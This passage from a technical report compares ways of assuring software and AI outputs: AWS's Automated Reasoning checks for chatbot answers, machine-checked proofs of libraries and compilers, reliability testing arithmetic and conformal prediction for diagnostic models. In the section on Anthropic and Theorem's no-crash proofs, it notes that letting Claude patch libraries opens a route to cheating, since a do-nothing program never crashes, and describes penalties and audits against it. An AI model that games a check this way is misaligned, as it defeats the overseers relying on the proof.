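| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
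| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| LINC, an earlier system that uses logic | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

Redundant translation cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut confirmed correct answers from 317 to 169. LINC made only one wrong approval, but it failed to process 696 of the 1,689 cases.

The single judge with extended reasoning confirmed more than three times as many correct answers as AWS's system did, and its approvals were almost as reliable. But it let through 8.8% of the faulty answers, compared with 1.8% for AWS's system. AWS's system therefore better suits a bank that would rather send a question to staff than give a wrong answer.

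An and colleagues acknowledge that mechanically altered answers may not resemble chatbots' real mistakes. Their altered dataset isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

Human review improved the results. The team spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's policy and ran 62 tests before and after. Wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and the share of correct answers that the system confirmed rose from 25% to 45.5%. However, only 18 of the tests had answers that the system should have refused, so zero errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The team had also used some of the tests while making the corrections.

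A chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to rewrite a rejected answer. In a test using policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers marked valid from 9% to 46%. The same checker graded the rewritten answers, so some of the increase may come from wrong approvals. A separate test used 14 questions that the source documents couldn't answer and allowed up to ten rounds. AWS's system approved an answer to one of them, while a panel of three language-model judges approved answers to nine.

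### One percent at volume

Suppose a bank's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day. If 1% of them are wrongly approved, 100 customers a day, or 36,500 a year, receive a false answer that the bank's records show as proven. At the measured rate of 0.6%, the number is about 59 a day.

The actual number of faulty answers approved depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A third of the answers in the benchmark were faulty, and a good chatbot should do better. If 5% of the bank's answers are faulty, that is 500 a day, and a system that approves 1.8% of them would let through nine. At the benchmark rate, it would also confirm only about 1,400 of the 9,500 correct answers, leaving about 8,100 to be rewritten or passed to staff. A validator should therefore ask for results on the bank's own questions and policy.

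Errors also add up within a single long task. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a calculation by AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. He calculated that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps. Similarly, if a checker has a 1% chance of a wrong approval on each check, its chance of getting through 100 checks without one is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%.

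That calculation assumes errors are independent, but a wrong rule produces the same error every time. With the 620 threshold, the bank could go weeks without a wrong approval and then wrongly approve every applicant from a marketing campaign aimed at people with scores around 650.

### What a valid result leaves out

A valid result covers only the facts for which the policy has variables. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The system might mark this valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. A mortgage applicant with a forged payslip could pass in the same way. The system will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it couldn't translate, and AWS tells customers to treat such items as a warning.

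The same documentation lists other limits. The checks don't protect against prompt injection, in which someone slips manipulative instructions into the text. They work only in English. They report problems but don't block the answer, so the bank's own software has to act on the result. In guidance for financial firms, AWS says automated reasoning needs precise rules and isn't suitable for subjective decisions. A lender could use it to check a minimum credit score but not a rule that a borrower must be "of good character".

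Peter van der Putten, who heads the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, said in ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* that he expected the previewed tool to be useful in narrow domains with known rules but not to be a "silver bullet". Leonid Feinberg, chief executive of Verax AI, thought language models were too unpredictable for such simple tools. The later benchmark supports van der Putten's view, since the system stopped most faulty answers but left most correct ones unconfirmed.

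### Rules that an auditor can read

Many companies have a second language model grade the first one's answers. AWS argues against this practice in *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, an article reposted by HKU SPACE, the University of Hong Kong's continuing-education school. AWS instead proposes giving each result with explicit rules that people can inspect.

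An and colleagues illustrate the difference with a park's ticket prices. A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 isn't enough for a low-season ticket, which normally costs seniors $35.75 with tax. Two Claude models from 2025 approved this answer, reasoning that the park's prepaid credits couldn't help because using them reduces the senior discount. But the solver found that buying $15 of credits for $9 lowers the total to $35.34, which anyone can confirm with a calculator.

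A valid result comes with the rules that support it, the version of the policy, and the values of the variables. The bank can log all of this, and someone else can check the reasoning with a different theorem prover. In the mortgage example, an auditor would find "score ≥ 620" in the log and could compare it with the 680 in the written policy. After correcting the rule, the bank could rerun past decisions and identify every customer affected.

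A language-model judge might have read the 680 correctly. But when it makes a mistake, it leaves only an explanation of that answer, with no fixed rule that the bank can correct for all later ones. The proof's explicit trail is therefore an advantage for auditors, even though the proof didn't prevent the error.

Somebody still has to read the rules, and there can be many of them. An and colleagues' translation of a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Byron Cook, a vice president in AWS's automated reasoning group, told VentureBeat that on some customers' data the tool performed about as well as people with the rulebook in front of them, which is a good result, though people make mistakes even with a rulebook.

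### Catching a mistranslation

Acar and Goldweber (2026) point out in *Safe Autoformalization* that a translated rule can be safe without matching the policy exactly. If a bank's policy requires a credit score of at least 680, enforcing 700 turns away some qualified applicants but never accepts anyone whose score is too low. Enforcing 620 is unsafe because it can accept applicants who score below 680.

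A method developed at AWS has a language model produce several candidate rules, which a solver sorts from strict to loose. The method starts with a strict rule that satisfies the policy, and a language model judges only the cases that the next, looser rule would add. If the candidates set minimum scores of 700, 680 and 620, for example, the model first checks whether people with scores from 680 to 699 qualify. They do, so the method moves to 680. People with scores from 620 to 679 don't, so it stops there.

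A wrong "no" from the model makes the rule stricter than necessary, but a wrong "yes" can make it unsafe. Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the chosen rule is always safe to enforce if the model never gives a wrong "yes". Nobody has proved that a language model meets this condition, so they also tested the method. In one study, experts judged its choice safe for all 20 AWS security properties. Picking the most common translation was unsafe in 25% of the cases, because several translations can agree on the wrong meaning. Automated Reasoning checks is stricter and requires three models to agree, but all three can still agree on the wrong meaning. Among 152 further statements, the researchers confirmed that their method made three unsafe choices, and there may be more because they inspected only the suspicious cases.

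Disagreement between translations can also reveal a problem in the original text. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, applied their tool VERIMED to 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of patients with kidney failure. A language model translated each requirement five times, and a solver found that the five versions differed in meaning for 12 of the requirements. For example, two requirements set different limits for detecting air at flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200 mL/min.

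The language model then reworded the 12 requirements until its translations agreed. The new wording was clear, but an engineer would still have to confirm that it had the right meaning.

VERIMED also found an alarm that could never sound. One requirement calls for an alarm if the pressure in the line returning blood to the patient falls below a limit. Under another, the pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If the software treats the second requirement as a fact, the alarm condition can never be met.

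To see whether the tool could catch wrong rules, Hall and Eiers planted one fault in each of the 64 requirements. In one case they reversed what the machine must do when the dialysis fluid is too cold. None of the faults created a contradiction, so a consistency check caught none of them. Comparing the faulty rules with the original translations caught 63. A bank translating its policy for the first time has no correct version to compare with, so it would need people to supply test cases with known answers. Hall and Eiers say they can't directly measure whether a translation matches the intended meaning, and they warn against safety-critical use without independent expert review.

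### Checking actions instead of sentences

In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, which applies automated reasoning to the actions of AI agents. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a language model drafts rules from a company's documents and people approve them. Software outside the agent then blocks any action that breaks a rule. LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages, plans to use Greenlight to check that its agents follow thousands of lenders' policies.

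An agent acts by sending a structured request with named fields, such as a loan amount and a credit score. The solver can read these values directly, so only the policy needs translating. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that mathematics can prove a rulebook consistent but not that it is right. For example, if the bank's agent tried to approve the customer with a score of 650, Greenlight would block it if the policy's minimum were 680 and allow it if the minimum were 620. Dickson adds that the proof relies on other software being accurate, so it wouldn't detect an identity check that wrongly returned "verified".

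## Proof and testing compared on the same software

Engineers have both proved and tested some ordinary programs, so we can see what each method misses. In some cases years of testing came first, and in others the developers published a proof and someone then tried to break the program.

### Proofs for libraries that testers had already searched

Most of the testing in these studies is fuzzing, in which a computer runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source libraries. Each library has one or more fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that pass random bytes to the library.

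In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem turned these harnesses into theorems. Their proofs for 123 libraries cover 239 harnesses. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the method:

1. The team compiled each harness and its library into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. The compiler added checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. Software combined the program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generated the statement to prove. It says that for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally.
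3. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked it. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, which nobody needs to read.
4. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version instead.

The last step makes cheating possible, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The team therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every change.

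The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that one, in the XML library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. Other bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try because long inputs are slow to run.

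It is less clear how much proof itself contributed, because Claude had to study the code closely to prove anything about it, and language models also find bugs without proving anything. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for one kind of bug, and the simplest worked best. But a search without a proof cannot show that no crash remains.

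The 239 harnesses are also the successes. Anthropic is publishing specifications for other programs that Claude could not prove.

### What the no-crash proofs leave out

The theorems describe a program that runs as a single thread on a modeled RISC-V machine with a fixed amount of memory. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. Most also use a different version of the C standard library, which the program loads when it starts.

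Leip's firm, Zellic, is working on proofs for x86, which is much harder to model. Zellic's first published proof assumes that the program runs on the exact processor in the team's development machine. The proof also does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the main part of the program begins.

A bigger gap is that each harness uses its library in only one way. Lim and colleagues wrote a small library to illustrate this, with three functions that open a block of data, read from it and close it. Suppose the block holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40, then tries to read 40 more. Only 24 are left, but the read function compares the request with the block's total size and allows it. It then copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the block, which could contain somebody else's data.

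The harness opens the block, reads once and closes it. One read from the start can never go past the end, so the no-crash theorem is true and Claude's method could prove it. But any program that reads in two steps could still hit the bug.

Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn the input into any permitted sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library correctly. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries but left the proofs as a challenge to others, because a prover would have to handle sequences of any length.

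Finally, a program can give wrong answers without crashing. Some harnesses check answers, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. The proof then covers that check too. Without such a check, a program that gives wrong answers could still satisfy the theorem, as would a mortgage calculator that approved every applicant.

### Comparing Python with a description of Python

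The same project also proved stronger properties. According to OpenNET, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results matched 99.95% of the time.

The other 0.05%, about 850 programs, all involved known edge cases. The proof couldn't have revealed these differences because it compared the interpreter with the description, whereas the tests compared it with the software that people use.

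*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) takes the opposite direction, starting from CPython itself. AI agents translated its functions line by line into Lean and tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. The agents then proved theorems about the translation, and a second agent reviewed the work. So far, 4,071 functions have passed, and the project covers 16% of CPython.

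This work produced 418 bug reports about software that almost every Python programmer relies on. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Andrews and Zhang explain that anyone writing a proof must specify what a function does in every case, including odd ones such as an object that changes a dictionary while being looked up in it. Python's manual barely describes such cases, and ordinary tests seldom include them.

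However, the theorems are about the Lean copies, and only testing connects a copy to the original C code. If the two differ on some rare input, the proof could be correct and the real function could still fail.

### Testing software that came with a proof

The best-known early comparison is *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) by Yang, Chen and colleagues. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, then ran the compiled versions to check that they behaved the same way, as they should if the compilers are correct. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

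One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. The team found errors in CompCert's front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. They also found that the developers' model of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction containing a number too large for it. They found no errors in CompCert's proved optimization stages, although they found optimization errors in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 the developers had fixed the front end, and the team found no further case of CompCert producing wrong code in about six years of processor time.

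Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked at a harder kind of software in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine fails. The researchers reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs:

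- Eleven were in the code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. In one system, a duplicated network message could make the data inconsistent.
- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the verification tools. One tool could report success after the prover had crashed.

None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Designers usually find these the hardest part to get right. But the bugs could still cause users to lose data or get wrong results, so the proof alone didn't make the systems reliable.

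A 2026 test had a similar outcome. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), a blogger describes removing the theorems and documentation and giving the code to a Claude agent with no indication that it had been verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program 105 million times.

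It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. That result isn't entirely due to the theorems, because the Lean language prevents most memory errors even in code that nobody has proved anything about. The agent did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The part that reads ZIP archives had no theorems. It accepts whatever size a file claims to have, so a 156-byte file that claims to hold several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and stop.
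- Lean's runtime, the C++ code underneath every compiled Lean program, had a buffer overflow. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If a file claims a size of 2^64 − 1, the largest number the computer can hold, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then reads in as much data as the file supplies.

The theorem about compressing and decompressing wouldn't have helped in either case, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker writes the file by hand.

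### Which faults survive a proof

In all three studies, proof removed the faults it was supposed to remove, including ones that depend on rare combinations of events. The remaining faults were in code next to the proved part, in the specification or model, or in the tools.

Faults collect at the interfaces because a proof assumes how everything outside the proved code behaves. A test runs that code with the real disk, network and runtime, so it can fail when an assumption is false, even one that nobody wrote down. Testers can therefore concentrate on the interfaces. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that does this, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A regulator that gives a proof certification credit, counting it toward a required objective, would still have reason to ask for such tests. The dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library whose developer advertised formal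 verification, also concerns what lay outside the proofs.

Faults in a specification survive unless somebody reads it and notices them, and there can be a lot to read, as with AWS's policy rules. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Nobody needs to review the 6.5 million lines of proof, but the proof also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, and a mistake in those could make the result meaningless.

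The wording of the final claim matters too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) presents a 1.6-million-line proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of code. Even so, according to the paper, the result should not be read as a vague claim that xv6 is bug-free, because the proof establishes only one precisely worded theorem.

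Faults in the tools are rarer but can affect every proof that uses them. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reported that Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the whole text. By using both, the firm proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

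The trick relies on an option that lets compiled code stand in for part of the proof, not on a fault in Lean's kernel. Lean lists the use of that option among the proof's assumptions. An auditor would have to ask for that list to see it, because the check mark alone doesn't show it. The Lean developers fixed the problem within five days.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that anyone can check a tester's bug report by repeating the steps and watching the program fail, but a reviewer can't check a proof's definitions, model and prover so directly. Keles is optimistic about proofs but wants people to name the properties proved instead of saying "formally verified software". This would help auditors, who need to compare the property with the vendor's claim.

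### Why this evidence doesn't extend to trained models

The no-crash project could generate its specifications automatically because a crash means the same thing for every program. The compression theorem was also easy to state. Nobody can write a similar specification for a network that looks for tumors, because it would have to define in pixel values which possible scans show a tumor. If doctors could write that definition, programmers could turn it into ordinary code, and the hospital wouldn't need a trained model.

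The software that runs a network is ordinary code, and engineers could prove that it never crashes and does its arithmetic correctly. But the same proof would hold if somebody replaced the network's weights with random numbers. The robustness properties in the verification competition do depend on the weights, but they are far from a full specification, because a proof of robustness can hold even when the diagnosis is wrong.

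Repairs also differ. When Claude's proof attempt exposed a bug in a library, Claude could change the faulty lines and prove the new version. A wrong diagnosis has no faulty line to change, so the developer has to retrain the network. Retraining can change the network's answers on other scans, and any earlier proof about the weights no longer applies.

Keles compares software to a car. The engine has a well-defined job, but no formula defines a comfortable seat, and correctness likewise gets harder to define as software gets closer to its users. This problem arises even in ordinary services. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes rewriting the service through which customers reach Claude. Customers rely on quirks that no test suite or written definition covers, so the engineers used the old service as the standard and had AI agents find where the new one differed.

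A hospital can't do the same with a diagnostic model, because it buys a new model to correct the old one's mistakes. The closest thing it has to a specification is a collection of past scans with doctor-confirmed diagnoses, and measuring a model against those scans is testing rather than proof.

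## What tests and statistical guarantees can show

When a hospital tests a diagnostic model on past scans, it gets a count of right and wrong answers. It can use statistics to turn that count into a claim about future patients. The strength of the claim depends on how many cases the hospital tested, how it chose them and what has changed since.

### How many trials support a claim

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures and wants to claim, with confidence C, that the failure rate is below p needs this chance to be at most 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

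n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a small value p, a tester needs about 3/p uses in a row without a failure, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a failure rate below one in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 such uses, or 4,603 at 99% confidence. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement at 95% confidence rises to about 4,740 uses.

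The formula can also be used backward, to get a limit on the error rate from test results. It gives the 15% upper limit on wrong approvals for AWS's corrected Ryanair rules, because a system with that error rate would still pass all 18 relevant tests about one time in 20.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were p or higher, at most 5% of such tests would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that the system meets the target. To calculate that probability, the tester would also need an estimate, made before the test, of how likely different failure rates were.

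### Fatal crashes and flight controls

The 3/p rule requires an impractical amount of testing when failures are very rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied it to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

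A real fleet will have some fatal crashes, and measuring its death rate takes much longer:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
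| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove a car is safe by test-driving it before release. Waymo's driverless cars have since driven a distance comparable to the 275 million miles, but only after entering service.

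Aviation sets a stricter target: a failure that could bring down an airliner should have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This target isn't excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a system failing at exactly this rate has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But under the 3/p rule, demonstrating the target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

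In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) used an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

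Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. They calculated the probability that it runs for another t hours as t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. A 50% chance of lasting another billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

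Testing is more practical for systems that rarely have to act. A reactor's shutdown system responds only to emergencies, so engineers can simulate centuries' worth of them in a short time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A flight control system processes ten or more inputs a second, so simulating them at that speed saves no time.

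Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that faster computers have made large simulations feasible. They say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the software that checks the results detects every failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

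### When a clean record misleads

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, that they match real use and that the system stays the same.

Test results are often not independent, because mistakes come in clusters. A self-driving car that enters an unexpected snowstorm may make one mistake after another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculated what happens when an assessor has some doubt about independence. In one example, the assessor is initially 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. Tests without failures raise the assessor's confidence in this claim at first, but after enough of them it starts to fall, because the tests may have been too easy or the software judging them may have missed failures.

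This decline doesn't happen if the system might have no faults. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 70% chance that the system is fault-free and a 10% chance that one result makes a similar result more likely. By Salako and Zhao's formula, the worst-case confidence then levels off near 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, however many tests the system passes. To raise that confidence further, the assessor needs other evidence, such as an inspection of the test equipment.

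The trials also have to resemble real use. The compression program lean-zip ran 105 million times without a memory error in its own code, so the 3/p rule suggests an error rate below one in 35 million. That rate would apply only to files like the ones the fuzzers generated. An attacker looks for a file that breaks the program, so the rate doesn't indicate how long an attack would take.

Finally, every repair restarts the count, because it can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system that engineers repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Repairs bring less and less improvement because testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about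 once in 5,000 years of running.

A vendor changes the system in the same way when it retrains its model or moves its product to a newer language model. Banks face a similar problem when they back-test a risk model on past data and then update it.

### Using a proof to shorten the tests

An assessor may have good reasons to trust a system before testing starts. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, show how to include those reasons in a safety calculation. Suppose engineers have verified the simple subsystem that brings a self-driving car to a safe stop, and this makes an assessor 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. They cautiously assume that a car that misses this target is only just worse than a human driver, because that case is the hardest to rule out.

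The odds that the car meets the target are therefore 9 to 1 at the start. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the road tests have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies them by roughly e^(np), where p is the human death rate per mile. The car therefore has to drive 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million.

If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds are 1 to 9 and must grow 171-fold. That takes 476 million miles, more than the simple formula requires. The saving therefore depends on whether the verification justifies 90% confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies the same kind of worst-case reasoning to the probability that software will keep running without a failure.

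### The probability of perfection

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) combine testing and proof in a single formula. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody expected it to be free of faults, so its target was at most one failure per 1,000 emergencies. The backup channel is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

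Engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two channels to find how often both will fail. If each fails once in 1,000 emergencies, they may fail together far more often than once in a million, because some emergencies are difficult for any design. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

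Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the backup is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in the way that matters, however long it runs. The answer doesn't depend on which emergency occurs. They also assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does. The reactor is then unprotected only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. If pA is the probability that the main channel fails in an emergency, and pB is the probability that the backup is imperfect, the probability of both is at most pA × pB.

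Both channels could also share a mistake, such as a wrong definition of an emergency. The assessor therefore adds a probability C for common faults. With PA and PB as the assessor's estimates of the two probabilities, the formula becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

In Littlewood and Rushby's example, C is 10⁻⁵, PA is 10⁻³ and PB is 10⁻². PA times PB is 10⁻⁵, so the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 emergencies. To support that figure by testing alone, the system would have to get through about 150,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. With the formula, the main channel needs about 3,000 such tests, and the assessor has to be 99% sure that the backup is perfect.

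A more thorough proof would not help much in this example. If PB fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, the total would only fall from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1 × 10⁻⁵, because C would stay the same.

An incident in 2005 shows how two systems can share a fault. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel pumps, and the one in charge could no longer send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning system used its output only if both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a flawed idea of how to judge whether a computer was healthy. A proof that each part met its requirements would not have found this flaw.

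#### Why the probability of imperfection is a judgment

Testers can estimate PA by counting failures, but not PB, because there is only one backup and it either has a fault or doesn't. Littlewood and Rushby treat PB as the assessor's degree of belief. That belief depends on how much of the backup the proof covers, how simple the design is, and how far the assessor trusts the specification and tools.

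A channel with a valid proof may still be imperfect, because its specification may be wrong. The proof of the insulin pump's dose cap, for example, is a good reason to believe that no dose will exceed 10 units, but the pump could still overdose someone if that cap is too high.

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of PB from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The 16 bugs found in three verified distributed systems show that a product with a proof can still have faults, but three systems are too few to give a rate. Assessors who discover that a proof is wrong still don't know how often the software fails.

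An assessor can also state their doubts as percentages. If they are 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million emergencies. Multiplying the two bounds gives 10⁻⁸, and adding the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 15%.

### Conformal prediction

Counting trials without a failure suits systems that almost never fail, but a diagnostic model makes mistakes regularly. Conformal prediction gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, with a statistical guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. It works with any model:

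1. The hospital sets aside n calibration patients, whose diagnoses it knows and whose data it didn't use to train the model.
2. It gives each of them a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model gave the truth a low probability.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the share of errors it will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
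4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If X is the new patient's data, Y the true diagnosis and C(X) the list, the guarantee is:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

For example, with 99 calibration patients and an α of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.80. The model gives a new patient's skin lesion a 62% probability of being a harmless mole, 27% of being melanoma and 11% of being a wart. The scores are 0.38, 0.73 and 0.89, so the list contains the mole and the melanoma but not the wart.

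Suppose the hospital sorts the new patient's score for the true diagnosis together with the other 99 scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. This proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the order in which the 100 patients arrived doesn't affect the probabilities.

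Even a poor model can meet the guarantee by producing long lists, since a list of every known disease always contains the right one. A buyer therefore needs to know how long the lists are as well as how often they include the right disease.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration groups the hospital might have drawn. With 99 calibration patients, a particular hospital's long-run rate will be between about 85% and 94% nine times out of ten. More calibration patients narrow this range. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the measured rate can fall below the promised one in real use, especially with methods that use data inefficiently.

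### Ninety percent overall and 70% for older patients

Coverage is the share of patients whose list contains the right diagnosis. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 800 of them under 80 and 200 aged 80 or older. The lists contain the right diagnosis for 760 of the younger patients (95%) and 140 of the older ones (70%). That is 900 of the 1,000 patients, so the hospital can truthfully report 90% coverage even though the lists omit the right diagnosis for 30% of older patients.

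Coverage for the older patients could be even lower. If the lists were right for all 800 younger patients, they could be right for only 100 of the 200 older ones (50%), and the total would still be 900. The lists could be wrong for everyone in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found such gaps in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Their models predict future brain scan and memory test results, and conformal prediction puts a range around each forecast. With standard methods, the ranges contained the true result as often as intended overall, but less often than intended for the high-risk group in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and predicted outcome. For example, ranges meant to contain the true result 90% of the time did so at only 33 of 40 visits (82.5%) for patients with more severe dementia.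 For groups defined by age, sex, education or race, the ranges met the intended rate on average, though some groups fell short.

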